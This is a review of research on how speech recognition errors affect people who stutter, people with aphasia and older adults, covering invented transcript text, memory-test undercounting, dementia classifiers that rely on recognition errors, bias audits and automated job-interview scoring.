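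The researchers then set higher thresholds, using recordings from 50 other people who stutter, and tested them on the same 41.

| Threshold set for | Requests cut off | Median wait after the speaker finishes |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

The longer wait affects every request, including fluent ones. Some phones avoid the problem by listening as long as the user holds down a button, and all 27 people in the survey who had this feature found it useful.

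*Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter. About 42% did not use voice-based AI tools. Those who used them often complained that assistants stopped listening during blocks, repetitions or long pauses.

### Repeated sounds that become extra words

Lea and colleagues also measured how accurately Apple's 2022 recogniser transcribed speech from all 91 people they had recorded. Most of the recordings were short commands, and the reference transcripts contained only the intended words.

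| Severity | Words with a disfluency | People | Average WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | up to 5% | 25 | 4.8% |
| Moderate | 6–20% | 44 | 13.6% |
| Severe | over 20% | 22 | 49.2% |

The rate for mild stutters was close to the roughly 5% that companies reported for the general public. Among the 41 people with moderate or severe stutters, 81% of the errors were insertions. For instance, if someone repeats the first syllable of "become", the transcript may show a separate word for each attempt. WER rose steeply with repetitions of words and parts of words but had no clear link to blocks, so the main problem blocks caused was speakers being cut off.

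Two changes reduced these errors without retraining the whole recogniser. Lea and colleagues first gave more weight to the language model and increased the penalty for each additional word, which cut the average WER for the 41 people from 25.4% to 12.4%. They then deleted fillers and improbable repetitions from the finished transcript, which lowered it to 9.9%. The share of commands the assistant misinterpreted fell from 10.4% to 5.4%. These gains may be smaller in free conversation, because commands are predictable and giving the language model more weight could make rare words harder to recognise. Deleting repetitions can also remove deliberate ones, as in "I am so so happy".

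### Real and artificial stuttering

*Lost in Transcription* (Mujtaba, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six recognisers: Whisper, wav2vec 2.0, and services from Google, IBM, Microsoft and Rev AI. Each was tested on 1,373 utterances from people who stutter and on the same sentences spoken by a computer-generated voice without the disfluencies. The average word error rate (WER) was 28.1% for the real speech and 10.5% for the computer voice. Whisper did best, with 12.1% for the real speech and 6.3% for the computer voice. Some of the gap may come from differences between a real interview and a clean synthetic recording.

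They also measured changes in meaning with BERTScore, which represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on its context, then matches it with the most similar word in the other text. Identical texts score 1. Whisper's score fell from 0.94 on the computer voice to 0.87 on the real speech, and wav2vec 2.0's fell from 0.87 to 0.55. But BERTScore can be too high for short phrases. In a later test by Toyin and colleagues, "your your bullet" scored 0.84 when the speaker had meant "you're a bully".

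In a second experiment, Mujtaba and colleagues added artificial disfluencies to audiobook recordings. The average WER rose from 7.1% to 29.5%, with large differences between types of disfluency.

| Added disfluency | WER without it | WER with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prolongation | 8% | 47% |
| "Um" or "uh" | 7% | 39% |
| Repeated word | 9–10% | 35–36% |
| Repeated phrase | 6–7% | 23–30% |
| Silence between words | 8% | 20% |
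| Silence within a word | 5% | 17% |

IBM's service accounts for most of the increase from silences, as the other five averaged 10% with silences between words and 7% with silences within words. The reference transcripts contained only the intended words, so each correctly transcribed "um" or repetition counted as an error. The prolongations were extreme, at 5 to 25 times the sound's original length.

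Real prolongations seem to be much easier for recognisers. In the 2026 test by Toyin and colleagues, they caused fewer errors than any other stuttering pattern, both for the recogniser that did best on intended speech and for the one that did best on verbatim speech.

### Newer tests by stuttering pattern

Sridhar and Wu tested two versions of Whisper, large-v2 and the newer large-v3, on 2,621 podcast clips.

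| Speech and reference transcript | Large-v2 | Large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 23.4% | 23.0% |
| Stuttered, intended speech | 48.9% | 42.0% |
| Stuttered, verbatim | 43.5% | 41.4% |

Even the fluent clips had a high word error rate, probably because each lasted only three seconds. The comparison between fluent and stuttered clips is therefore more useful than the rates themselves. The difference between them was smaller with the newer version, but it remained. Clips with sound repetitions had the highest error rates with both versions.

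Large-v3 was better on every pattern except repeated words, which it was worse at keeping when the reference was verbatim. It also kept fewer repeated sounds in at least some clips, writing "so just" where large-v2 had written "So, j-j-j-j-j-just".

On longer interview recordings, Toyin and colleagues found a WER of 16.1% for large-v3 against intended speech, slightly worse than NVIDIA's Canary. Repeated parts of syllables and repeated groups of syllables were the hardest patterns, and they often produced wrong words. When one speaker said "just kind of bur- bureaucratic stuff", Canary wrote "just kind of your bureaucratic self". A reader of that transcript would get the wrong meaning and couldn't tell that the speaker had stuttered.

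None of these newer tests included Apple's recogniser, so they don't show how much it has improved since 2022. Lea and colleagues also ran their recordings through Apple's older systems and found that WER fell from 29.5% to 19.9% between 2017 and 2022. If progress has continued at that rate, the 49.2% for severe stutters is probably out of date.

### Recognition errors by type of aphasia

*AphaVoice* (2026), which describes a synthetic voice that imitates aphasia, cites earlier research with an average WER of 38% on aphasic speech. In their 2023 test, Mei and colleagues found much lower rates of 12% to 17% for people with aphasia, compared with 6% to 9% for the control group. They cleaned the transcripts thoroughly, which may partly explain why their rates for aphasic speech were below 38%.

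The average for all people with aphasia conceals large differences:

| Type of aphasia | People | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| Anomic (mild, fluent) | 98 | 11.7% |
| Conduction | 32 | 15.9% |
| Wernicke's | 19 | 17.8% |
| Broca's | 89 | 21.5% |
| Global (most severe, non-fluent) | 12 | 30.5% |

The best service for one patient may be a poor choice for another. Whisper ranked third of the six services on anomic aphasia and last on global aphasia, although the global aphasia result comes from only 12 people. At least one service, Google's, has since replaced the model that Mei and colleagues used.

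Clinical tasks can be harder for a recogniser than conversation. In a naming test, a patient names a picture with one word, so the recogniser has no surrounding words to use as context. *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that Whisper did badly on such a test with people who had had a stroke. Fine-tuning cut the patients' WER by 71%, but the improvement did not carry over well to a different set of recordings.

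### Invented text and long silences

Recognisers can also write whole sentences that nobody spoke. Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 interview segments through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. They then hand-checked the segments whose two transcripts differed and contained extra words. This method misses invented text that was identical in both transcripts, so the true rate may be higher.

Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Among speakers of similar age, sex, education and other characteristics, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%. The average participant contributed about 30 segments. At a rate of 1.7%, an interview of that length has about a 40% chance of containing invented text at least once, if the errors occur independently.

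The researchers classed 38% of the transcripts with invented text as harmful. Some contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, for example, Whisper added that he had "killed a number of people". Other transcripts contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and a third group had phrases typical of broadcasters or websites, such as "Thank you for watching!"

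Long silences made invented text more likely, but they explain only part of the difference between the groups. In the researchers' regression, the 26-point difference in silence between people with aphasia and the control group raises the odds of invented text by about 28%. Aphasia itself raises them by a further 44%, though that estimate is less certain. Among people with aphasia, segments with invented text averaged 42.4% silence, compared with 40.6% for the others, so silence is a poor predictor of which segments will contain invented text.

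Whisper improved soon afterwards. In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments that had produced invented text, and only 12 still did. Chance can't account for that drop, because these segments had produced invented text about 83% of the time in the earlier runs. They found no comparable inventions when they ran the same segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. Choosing segments on which Whisper had failed biased the comparison against Whisper, but Mei and colleagues also found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts.

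The problem had not gone away for people who stutter. Sridhar and Wu ran large-v2 on their podcast clips in late 2024 and large-v3 in early 2025, and counted the clips with invented text:

| Speech | Large-v2 | Large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| All stuttered clips | 14.0% | 2.9% |
| Prolongations | 15.4% | 1.5% |
| Sound repetitions | 22.6% | 6.9% |

The rate for stuttered speech fell by almost four fifths but was still about three times the rate for fluent speech. Large-v2 often added stock phrases or unrelated passages, while large-v3 usually added a word or two to complete a sentence. Both sometimes transcribed a stutter as demeaning noises. When one speaker stuttered on "earth", large-v3 wrote "oink" six times.

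Whisper still writes text when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that large-v3 did so for 40.3% of recordings without speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares nine dictation setups. Whisper-1, the version OpenAI offers as an online service, was the most accurate on quiet English speech but wrote text for every clip without speech. A clip with no speech is a more extreme case than a sentence with a long block, so these rates don't apply directly to people who stutter.

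Other versions of Whisper may be safer. Wagner and colleagues ran CrisperWhisper, their verbatim version, on the recordings Koenecke and colleagues had used. It produced no harmful invented text, though it got stuck repeating itself on ten recordings.

### Speakers and clinicians want different transcripts

People who stutter or have aphasia usually want a transcript of what they meant to say. One person in the survey by Lea and colleagues had given up dictating text messages because the transcripts included every filler and made no sense. Mei and colleagues showed six people with aphasia several versions of a sentence, and all six preferred the one without fillers, fragments or repetitions.

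In the 2026 survey by Toyin and colleagues, people who stutter generally found intended-speech transcripts, which leave out disfluencies, more useful. The 30 speech-language pathologists surveyed preferred verbatim transcripts for assessment and planning therapy.

A transcript that leaves out disfluencies can change a clinical result. Suppose a man is disfluent on 24 of 300 words, or 8%, which counts as a moderate stutter on the scale that Lea and colleagues used. If the recogniser leaves out half of the disfluencies, a tool that counts them in the transcript will find 4% and rate his stutter as mild. The tool would also miss his blocks and prolongations unless it analysed the recording. About 80% of the pathologists who expressed a preference wanted software that shows when each stutter happens, and so did 65% of the people who stutter.

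The same person may want different transcripts at different times. Some people with aphasia told Mei and colleagues that they were interested in fuller transcripts as a record of their progress in therapy. Sridhar and Wu argue that verbatim transcripts also give people who stutter more control over how their speech appears in writing.

A verbatim transcript is the safer starting point if the recogniser gets the words right, because software can remove hesitations from it but can't restore them to a clean transcript. In the test by Toyin and colleagues, one speaker said "i had the th the th th therapy". NVIDIA's CTC system, the best of the 11 on verbatim speech, transcribed this as "i had the ta the ta they they a rapi". Deleting the repetitions from that transcript would not recover the word "therapy".

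## How transcription errors change memory tests and dementia screening

Tools that assess memory use transcripts in two main ways. Some count correct answers, such as the words a person recalls from a list, so each correct word the recogniser misses lowers the score. Others calculate features of the transcript, such as sentence length or range of vocabulary, and a classifier uses these to label the speaker as healthy or impaired. Recognition errors can shift the classifier's result in either direction, and in some experiments classifiers have labelled speakers more accurately from transcripts with many errors than from correct ones.

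### Counting the words that people recall

Gordon and Wais (2025), in *Accuracy of Speech-to-Text Transcription in a Digital Cognitive Assessment for Older Adults*, tested a word-counting tool on 223 adults aged 60 to 85 with no history of neurological or psychiatric disorders. The participants heard a list of 16 nouns and recalled it at several points during the session. They also had a minute to name animals and another to say words beginning with B. An iPad recorded the answers, Apple's recogniser transcribed them, and a program counted the correct words. A researcher then listened to a separate recording and corrected the transcripts and scores.

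The corrected scores were higher on every task.

| Task | Automatic score | Corrected score | Average loss (words) | Loss in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate recall, five rounds | 47.13 | 47.87 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Recall after a short delay | 11.21 | 11.37 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Recall after a long delay | 10.50 | 11.11 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Recall with category cues | 10.56 | 11.71 | 1.15 | 0.38 |
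| Words beginning with B | 15.04 | 15.87 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Animals | 16.72 | 18.39 | 1.66 | 0.33 |

The last column matters most, because clinicians interpret these scores by comparing them with norms for people of the same age, sex and education:

z = (person's score − average for the norm group) / standard deviation of the norm group

The centre that uses this test classes people as below average if their z-score is −1.5 or lower on any word recall task or on any two tasks, or −2 or lower on any one task. Gordon and Wais decided that a loss of half a standard deviation was enough to matter. They rounded that threshold to the nearest half word, so the last column is approximate. None of the average losses reached the threshold, so they concluded that the errors were too small to have a practical effect.

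That conclusion holds for the average participant but may not hold for everyone. Individual losses on the animal task had a standard deviation of about 1.8 words, so between a quarter and a third of the participants probably lost three or more animals, which is above the threshold of 2.5. Most of them would have kept the same classification, because a loss changes it only for someone near a cutoff. But even if everyone lost exactly 1.66 animals, there would be more false alarms. If scores follow a normal curve, about 2.3% of healthy people have a z-score of −2 or lower, and lowering every score by a third of a standard deviation raises that to nearly 5%.

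Some of the animal names were lost because of problems with the scoring program. For example, it split "sea otter" into "sea" and "otter", and its list of animals was incomplete.

The losses did not generally grow with age. People in their sixties and seventies lost about 1.7 animal names on average, and the 21 people aged 80 and over lost 1.4. The exception was recall with category cues, where the oldest group lost 1.9 words, above the threshold of 1.5. Gordon and Wais attribute this to the task's design. Participants had to press an extra button to start the recording, and they often answered before pressing it. Even a perfect recogniser would have missed those words, as it would when a voice assistant stops listening too early.

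The conditions were also favourable in other ways. The researchers told participants to speak clearly and to avoid "um" and comments such as "that's all I remember". The program also corrected known mishearings, such as "swirl" for "squirrel", which was possible because the task had only 16 right answers. Leaving hesitations out of the transcript doesn't affect the score in a test like this, and the program deleted any that remained.

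### Larger losses at a memory clinic

The losses were much larger in *The Reliability and Clinical Validation of Automatically-Derived Verbal Memory Features* (Possemis, ter Huurne and colleagues, 2024), a study of 138 patients at a Dutch memory clinic. Half had mild cognitive impairment (MCI) or mild dementia, and half had subjective cognitive decline, meaning memory complaints that the clinic's tests did not confirm. Each patient saw 15 one-syllable nouns and recalled as many as possible, five times over, for a maximum score of 75. An app counted the words with speech recognition, and a clinician scored the same test independently.

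The app counted fewer words than the clinician for all but one patient, by 7 words on average. It missed more than 14 words for 13 patients, and 38 for one of them. The app's average score was 37.6 for the patients without confirmed impairment and 24.1 for the others, a difference of 13.5. Missing more than 14 words could lower a patient's score from the first group's average to below the second's.

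After a 20-minute delay, the patients recalled the list again. This time the app missed an average of 1 word out of a possible 15, but it missed more than 4 words for 7 patients.

On immediate recall, the Dutch app missed about 18% of the correct words, compared with 1.5% in the iPad study. The studies used different recognisers and tested different people, and memory-clinic patients may be harder to understand than healthy volunteers. One-syllable words also contain little sound for a recogniser to identify.

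The app's undercount varied greatly between patients, so adding 7 words to every score wouldn't correct the scores. If a tool undercounted everyone by 7 words, it would still rank people correctly, but it would cause harm when a clinic compared its scores with norms based on human scoring.

The app's scores matched the clinician's less closely for patients without confirmed impairment. Possemis and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. On immediate recall it was 0.77 for these patients and 0.88 for the impaired group, though the margins of error were wide. In the worst cases, patients spoke very quietly or listed words quickly without pausing. People often hurry through a list before they forget it, and about half of the recalled words came in the first ten seconds. People with better memories say more words in that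 rush, so the recogniser can miss more of them.

The pattern is reversed for voice commands, where Cohn and colleagues found the most errors for people with dementia. Participants in that study all read the same words, but on a memory test healthier people say more words and may say them faster, so a recogniser can distort the highest scores the most.

The app also could not detect intrusions, which are words the patient "recalls" that were never on the list. Intrusions may be an early sign of cognitive decline, and a clinician would notice them, but a count of correct words leaves them out.

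### Fast answers and a newer recogniser

A newer recogniser had similar trouble with unimpaired people. In *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment*, Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2025) used Whisper large-v3 to score the Syndrom-Kurz-Test, a German test of memory and attention. The recordings were of 158 patients at a memory clinic in Nuremberg, all wearing surgical masks and some with strong regional accents. The table shows how closely the automatic scores correlated with experts' scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

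| Group | People | With manual transcripts | With Whisper transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No impairment | 68 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| MCI | 44 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Dementia | 46 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Everyone | 158 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The correlations for unimpaired people may be lower partly because their scores vary less. Errors of the same size lower a correlation more when scores are close together, and the correlation was also lowest for this group when the transcripts were manual. But switching to Whisper lowered it by 0.19 for unimpaired people and by only 0.04 or 0.05 for the other groups.

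For unimpaired people, the correlation with experts' scores fell most on a timed task in which patients say a sequence of letters, from 0.58 with manual transcripts to 0.18 with Whisper's. Whisper's WER on this task was 105% for unimpaired people, 53% for people with MCI and 63% for people with dementia. Braun and colleagues found that the unimpaired patients spoke quickly and fluently, and that the unusual string of letters caused Whisper to add repetitions that the patients hadn't said. Patients with more impairment often paused and used the full 60 seconds, which made their letters easier to recognise.

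The scoring rule can make such failures worse. The score on this task is the time a person takes. If the program finds no valid letters in the transcript, it treats the task as unanswered and records 60 seconds. A healthy patient who finished in 20 seconds would then get the score of someone three times as slow, while the score of a patient who needed the full minute would barely change.

These errors were specific to the recogniser. When the researchers replaced Whisper on this task with an older system that they restricted to the expected answers, the correlation for unimpaired people rose from 0.18 to 0.91.

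Most of this is not visible in the correlation of 0.77 for everyone combined. A clinic that saw only that figure might think the tool worked fairly well for all its patients, but a screening test has to be most accurate for people with little or no impairment. Leaving out speakers whom the recogniser transcribes very poorly can have a similar effect, because they are the people most likely to receive a wrong score. *Automated Evaluation of Standardized Dementia Screening Tests* (2022), an earlier study of 30 patients, reports higher agreement with experts after excluding such speakers.

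### Deleted words and damaged grammar

Dementia classifiers usually work on spontaneous speech, which has no list of right answers. In the most common task, the speaker describes the "Cookie Theft" picture, a drawing of a kitchen where a boy on a stool takes cookies while the sink overflows. DementiaBank, a research collection of recordings, contains hundreds of these descriptions.

Balagopalan, Shkaruta and Novikova (2020), in *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, tested which kinds of recognition errors most impair detection. They added random errors to manual DementiaBank transcripts from 117 people with Alzheimer's disease and 93 healthy people. A neural network then classified each transcript using 507 features of the speaker's language and voice. Deleting 40% of the words lowered the classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, by more than 10%.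 Substituting 40% of the words lowered it by 6.3%, and inserting the same number lowered it by 2.8%.

Deletions did more damage because many of the features, such as average clause length, describe grammar. If someone says "the boy is standing on a stool" and the recogniser writes "tool" for "stool", the sentence has the wrong meaning but the same structure. If it drops "is" and "on", leaving "the boy standing a stool", a program that analyses grammar will find a different and simpler structure.

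The results fit this explanation. Balagopalan and colleagues found 18 features that correlated more strongly with the number of deletions than with other errors, and 15 of them described grammar or how the account was organised. Features of this type also influenced the classifier's decisions most. Deletions again did the most damage in a second set of picture descriptions, from 97 people over 50.

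Real recognisers make all three kinds of error at once and don't delete words at random, so the researchers also tested the classifier with transcripts from one.

| | Manual transcripts | Automatic transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.2% | 75.0% |
| Sensitivity | 79.3% | 76.0% |
| Specificity | 80.8% | 74.4% |

Most of the additional errors affected healthy people. The fall in specificity means about 15 more false alarms among the dataset's 229 recordings of healthy people, while the fall in sensitivity means about 6 more missed cases among its 180 recordings of people with Alzheimer's disease.

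The recogniser in this experiment is now old, as are the ones in *A Review of Automated Speech and Language Features* (2019). The review describes a larger loss in a classifier that separated patients with dementia from patients whose memory problems had another cause. The classifier's accuracy was over 90% with manual transcripts and 79% with automatic ones.

### Which corrections help a classifier

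*Evaluating Web-Based Automatic Transcription for Alzheimer Speech Data* shows that the effect of errors depends on the task. The researchers recorded 72 memory-clinic patients and 77 healthy people as they described the Cookie Theft picture, recounted a pleasant experience and read a paragraph aloud. Google's recogniser transcribed the recordings, and human transcribers corrected the transcripts. The researchers then tested how well several types of classifier could distinguish the patients from the healthy people using the uncorrected and corrected transcripts.

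The table gives the results as AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate. AUC equals the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen patient as more likely to be impaired than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Each range covers the results from the different types of classifier.

| Task | WER, healthy | WER, patients | AUC, automatic | AUC, corrected |
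|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture description | 34% | 38% | 0.62–0.67 | 0.69–0.74 |
| Pleasant experience | 24% | 29% | 0.50–0.63 | 0.64–0.68 |
| Reading aloud | 15% | 23% | 0.59–0.68 | 0.59–0.68 |

Correcting the transcripts helped on both spontaneous tasks. On the pleasant-experience task, one type of classifier did no better than guessing when it used automatic transcripts. Correction made no real difference on the reading task, probably because most of that task's features measured timing and came from the audio.

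Some of the improvement may come from punctuation rather than corrected words. The human transcribers added full stops and question marks, which Google's transcripts almost entirely lacked. A program needs sentence boundaries to measure sentence length or grammar, so a recogniser with better punctuation might recover part of the loss even if it got just as many words wrong.

Adding "um", "uh" and silent pauses to the corrected transcripts had no clear effect on the classifiers. The classifiers for the spontaneous tasks had no features that measured pauses directly, so this result doesn't show that hesitations are irrelevant to detecting dementia.

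Hesitations did help a classifier built to use them. Rohanian, Hough and Purver (2021), in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition Using Acoustic, Lexical, Disfluency and Speech Pause Features*, chose IBM's recogniser because it does not filter out disfluencies. They marked self-corrections and hesitations in its transcripts and used word timings to find silences of half a second or more. Adding these disfluencies and pauses to the words raised their classifier's accuracy on the test recordings from 76% to 81%. A recogniser that deletes hesitations would remove some of this information, though the timings might still reveal the pauses. The same additions did not help another classifier predict which patients would decline over the next two years.

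Some measures of language hardly change with automatic transcription. *Spoken Language Analysis in Aging Research* (2025) compares transcripts from Whisper and otter.ai with human-corrected ones for 238 older adults. The program LIWC counted the words in each transcript that belong to categories such as emotions, and its results for the automatic and corrected transcripts had an average correlation of 0.98. Tagging filler words such as "like" and "well" by hand affected only two categories, filler words and internet slang. However, word categories are not very sensitive to transcription errors. A few missing words barely change the share of emotional words in a transcript, but they can break up the grammar of their sentences.

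### When errors make classification more accurate

Recognition errors can also contain information about the speaker. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Useful Blunders*, ran several recognisers on the recordings in ADReSS, a set of 156 Cookie Theft descriptions from DementiaBank. Half of the speakers had dementia, and half were healthy people of similar age and sex. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each recogniser's transcripts, using BERT, a language model that learns from patterns of words instead of a fixed list of features.

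A BERT classifier labelled 82.6% of the test speakers correctly using manual transcripts. Its highest accuracy with automatic transcripts was 86.7%, even though those transcripts had a word error rate (WER) of 36.1%. The most accurate recogniser had a WER of 28.5%, but its transcripts did not give the highest classification accuracy.

The likely reason is that the recogniser fails more often on impaired speech. Li and colleagues estimated how much each word or phrase pushed the classifier towards "healthy" or "dementia". Correct descriptions of details in the scene, such as the overflowing sink and the stool, mostly pushed it towards "healthy", while misspellings, non-words and stray single letters pushed it towards "dementia". The recognisers in this study build words from separate letters, so unclear speech can come out as nonsense instead of a plausible wrong word. Because the classifier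 learned from the same recogniser's transcripts, it could treat that nonsense as a sign of dementia.

More accurate transcription can remove signs of dementia that a classifier relies on. One speaker with severe impairment scored 10 out of 30 on a standard cognitive test. The classifier estimated a 50.5% probability of dementia from this speaker's first automatic transcript. The researchers then added a language model to the recogniser, which made its transcripts more accurate overall, but the estimate for this speaker fell to 2.6%.

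*Detecting Dementia from Face-Related Features with Automated Computational Methods* reports that Weiner and colleagues had already found that transcription quality alone was a reliable sign of dementia.

The size of the benefit from transcription errors is less certain than the headline result suggests. The ADReSS test set has 48 people, so the difference between 82.6% and 86.7% is about two people. Li and colleagues also tried 20 combinations of recogniser and settings, and the best one will look good partly by luck. They repeated the training 100 times for each combination, but always tested on the same 48 people.

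A larger comparison on the same recordings suggests the benefit is modest. In *Beyond Manual Transcripts*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested 18 recognisers, each with and without fine-tuning on similar recordings, and classified the resulting 36 sets of transcripts by three methods. The best accuracy with automatic transcripts was 85.4%, compared with 79.2% to 81.7% for manual ones. But the automatic transcripts beat the manual ones in only 21 of the 108 comparisons. Some of those wins are probably due to chance, since classifying one more test speaker correctly raises accuracy by 2.1 percentage points.

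The more robust finding is that a classifier can do nearly as well with very poor transcripts as with better ones. The least accurate recogniser got 69% of the words wrong, but classification using its transcripts was still 72% to 74% accurate.

Liu and colleagues also found that, for people with Alzheimer's disease, the automatic transcripts had fewer words, shorter sentences and a higher share of fillers and repetitions than the manual ones. The recogniser had exaggerated existing differences in their speech. A classifier may need very little beyond such differences to do fairly well on these recordings. Braun and colleagues reached up to 73% accuracy on ADReSS using only the number of words and the age of the patient or interviewer.

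These results are compatible with the damage that Balagopalan and colleagues found. Their simulated errors were equally common in both groups, so the errors destroyed information without adding any. Real errors both destroy and add information, and the balance depends on how much more often the recogniser fails on impaired speech. In the study with Google's recogniser, the WER on the picture task was 34% for healthy people and 38% for patients. This difference is so small that the errors could give a classifier very little information about who was impaired, which may be why correcting them helped.

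### Healthy people who are hard to recognise

A classifier that learns to treat garbled text as a sign of dementia may mislabel healthy people whose speech the recogniser garbles for another reason. Suppose that in the training data, the recogniser garbles 40% of the descriptions by people with dementia and 10% of those by healthy people. If the two groups are the same size, the probability that a garbled description comes from someone with dementia is

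P(dementia | garbled) = (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.8

The tool then goes into use with speakers whose accent causes the recogniser to garble 40% of all descriptions, whatever the speaker's health. For these speakers, the same calculation gives

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.5

For speakers with this accent, garbled text in a transcript doesn't help distinguish people with dementia from healthy people, but the classifier still counts it as strong evidence of dementia. Garbled text is also four times as common in transcripts of healthy people with this accent as in those of the healthy people in the training data.

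In *Useful Blunders*, transcripts that consisted only of stray letters pushed the classifier towards "dementia". Li and colleagues listened to those stretches of audio and found that most were noisy, with nearly inaudible speech. They point out that this may not be a coincidence, since someone with dementia might speak away from the microphone. But a healthy person's speech could also be transcribed as stray letters if they used a cheap microphone.

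The training data make errors of this kind hard to detect. Many of the speakers in that study were white, non-Hispanic Americans from the northern United States, so the classifier was trained on few examples of how the recogniser transcribes healthy people with other accents. High accuracy on test speakers from the same collection doesn't show that the tool is safe to use on other groups.

There is direct evidence of more false alarms for some accents. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) tests classifiers on healthy people in the UK and gives these results for two groups:

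| Healthy speakers | Labelled MCI | Labelled dementia | Total mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, speak only English | 11% | 5% | 16% |
| Asian, multilingual, South Yorkshire accent | 10% | 25% | 35% |

The multilingual speakers were about twice as likely as the monolingual speakers to get a wrong label, and the difference was entirely in the more serious label. Recognition errors could explain this, but so could differences between the groups in vocabulary, grammar or age. The result therefore shows that healthy speakers are at risk of being mislabelled, but not how much of that risk comes from the recogniser.

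A classifier that relies on recognition errors may also miss dementia in a person who speaks clearly into a good microphone, because that person's transcript will have fewer errors than those of most patients in the training data.

Relying on errors also ties a classifier to one version of a recogniser. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 had the lowest WER, at 26.4%, compared with 28.7% for large-v2. But when the classifiers used features such as vocabulary and sentence length, accuracy was 77.1% with large-v3 and 85.4% with large-v2. The difference is only four people, so it could be chance. Still, a company that updates its recogniser to reduce errors can't assume that its dementia classifier will also improve, and should retest the two together.

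### Results by age, accent and education

Few of these studies show whether errors affect some groups' results more than others'. Gordon and Wais break down the lost words by age, but they mention heavy accents only as occasional problem cases. Possemis et al. and Braun et al. compare people with different degrees of impairment. All the patients in the Dutch study were white and spoke Dutch, so it couldn't have found an effect of accent. Balagopalan et al. and Li et al. don't report results separately by age, accent or education.

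Neither does the study with Google's recogniser, although its two groups differed in first language and age. English was not the first language of 21% of the healthy people and 13% of the patients. If accents caused some of the errors, those errors would have been slightly more common among the healthy people, making recognition failure a less reliable sign of illness. The patients were also about six years older on average, so a classifier could partly have been detecting age.

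Researchers have recently begun to audit dementia classifiers for fairness, with mixed results. *Listening for Alzheimer's clues* reports that most of its models showed no bias by sex, age or years of education, but the one that separated MCI from Alzheimer's dementia showed some bias by sex. That model relied mainly on how many different animals a person could name in a fluency test, the task on which Apple's recogniser lost the most words.

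*Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults* gives a less favourable result. Its best model for detecting MCI combined sound, language and demographic information and had an AUC of 0.69. Before correction for bias, the model had an equalised odds ratio below 0.5 for every characteristic tested. As usually defined, this ratio compares groups on how often the model correctly flags impaired people and how often it wrongly flags healthy people. A value of 1 means that the groups have equal rates, and a value below 0.5 means that at least one rate is more than twice as high in one group as in another. The ratio can be unstable in small samples, because a few false alarms may double a group's rate.

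*The Voice of Equity* (2026) audits classifiers for bias by gender, age, education and language. It uses the same equalised odds standard, along with equality of opportunity, which requires only that the test detect the same share of impaired people in every group. The pattern of bias differed between classifier designs, so an audit of one tool is a poor guide to the bias in another.

Whether a tool counts as fair can also depend on the measure used. *Evaluating Spoken Language as a Biomarker for Automated Screening of Cognitive Impairment* (2025) calls its model fair because it had high demographic parity by sex and age, meaning that it flagged similar shares of each group. But a test can do that and still be much less accurate for one group. Suppose a test flags 30 of 100 people in their eighties and 30 of 100 people in their sixties. If 30 of the older people have dementia and the test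 finds 27 of them, it has wrongly flagged 3 of the 70 healthy ones. If 10 of the younger people have dementia and it finds 9, it has wrongly flagged 21 of the 90 healthy ones. The test has perfect demographic parity, but its false alarm rate is 4% for the older group and 23% for the younger group.

Tools that skip the transcript can be biased as well. *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection* (Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues, 2026) used DementiaBank recordings to test classifiers that rely only on the sound of the voice, and found that performance differed by speakers' gender, age and whether they had depression. Unequal results from a dementia classifier therefore don't prove that speech recognition is at fault. To measure how much speech recognition contributes, researchers could give the same classifier manual and automatic transcripts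 of each group and see how much the gap between the groups changes.

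## Job interviews, language tests and clinical records

Researchers measured how recognition errors affect dementia screening by running the same classifier on automatic and corrected transcripts. The evidence on job interviews, language tests and clinical records shows errors in the transcripts, but their effect on an older or disfluent person's job application, test score or medical record is mostly inferred.

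### How an automated interview produces a score

In an automated video interview, the applicant hears a recorded question, gets a set time to prepare and then records an answer. *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed against the software company Intuit and the interview company HireVue, describes how HireVue's platform can score the recording. A recogniser transcribes the answer, and a second AI system interprets the transcript. A machine-learning model then uses that interpretation to rate the applicant on the skills the job requires. The employer gets a report and can send the applicant feedback.

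A single wrong word can matter a lot in such a system. Suppose an applicant is asked how to deal with an employee who arrives late, and answers "I wouldn't give her a warning the first time". If the transcript has "would" for "wouldn't", the second system will receive the opposite of what the applicant said. A missing "um" should do little harm, and may even help the applicant, because it makes the transcript more fluent than the speech was.

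Applicants with severe stutters probably face a greater risk. Apple's 2022 recogniser often turned the repeated sounds of severe stuttering into extra words, and those words might lead a scoring model to rate a good answer as confused. But Lea and colleagues' tests of that recogniser don't show how these errors affect interview scores.

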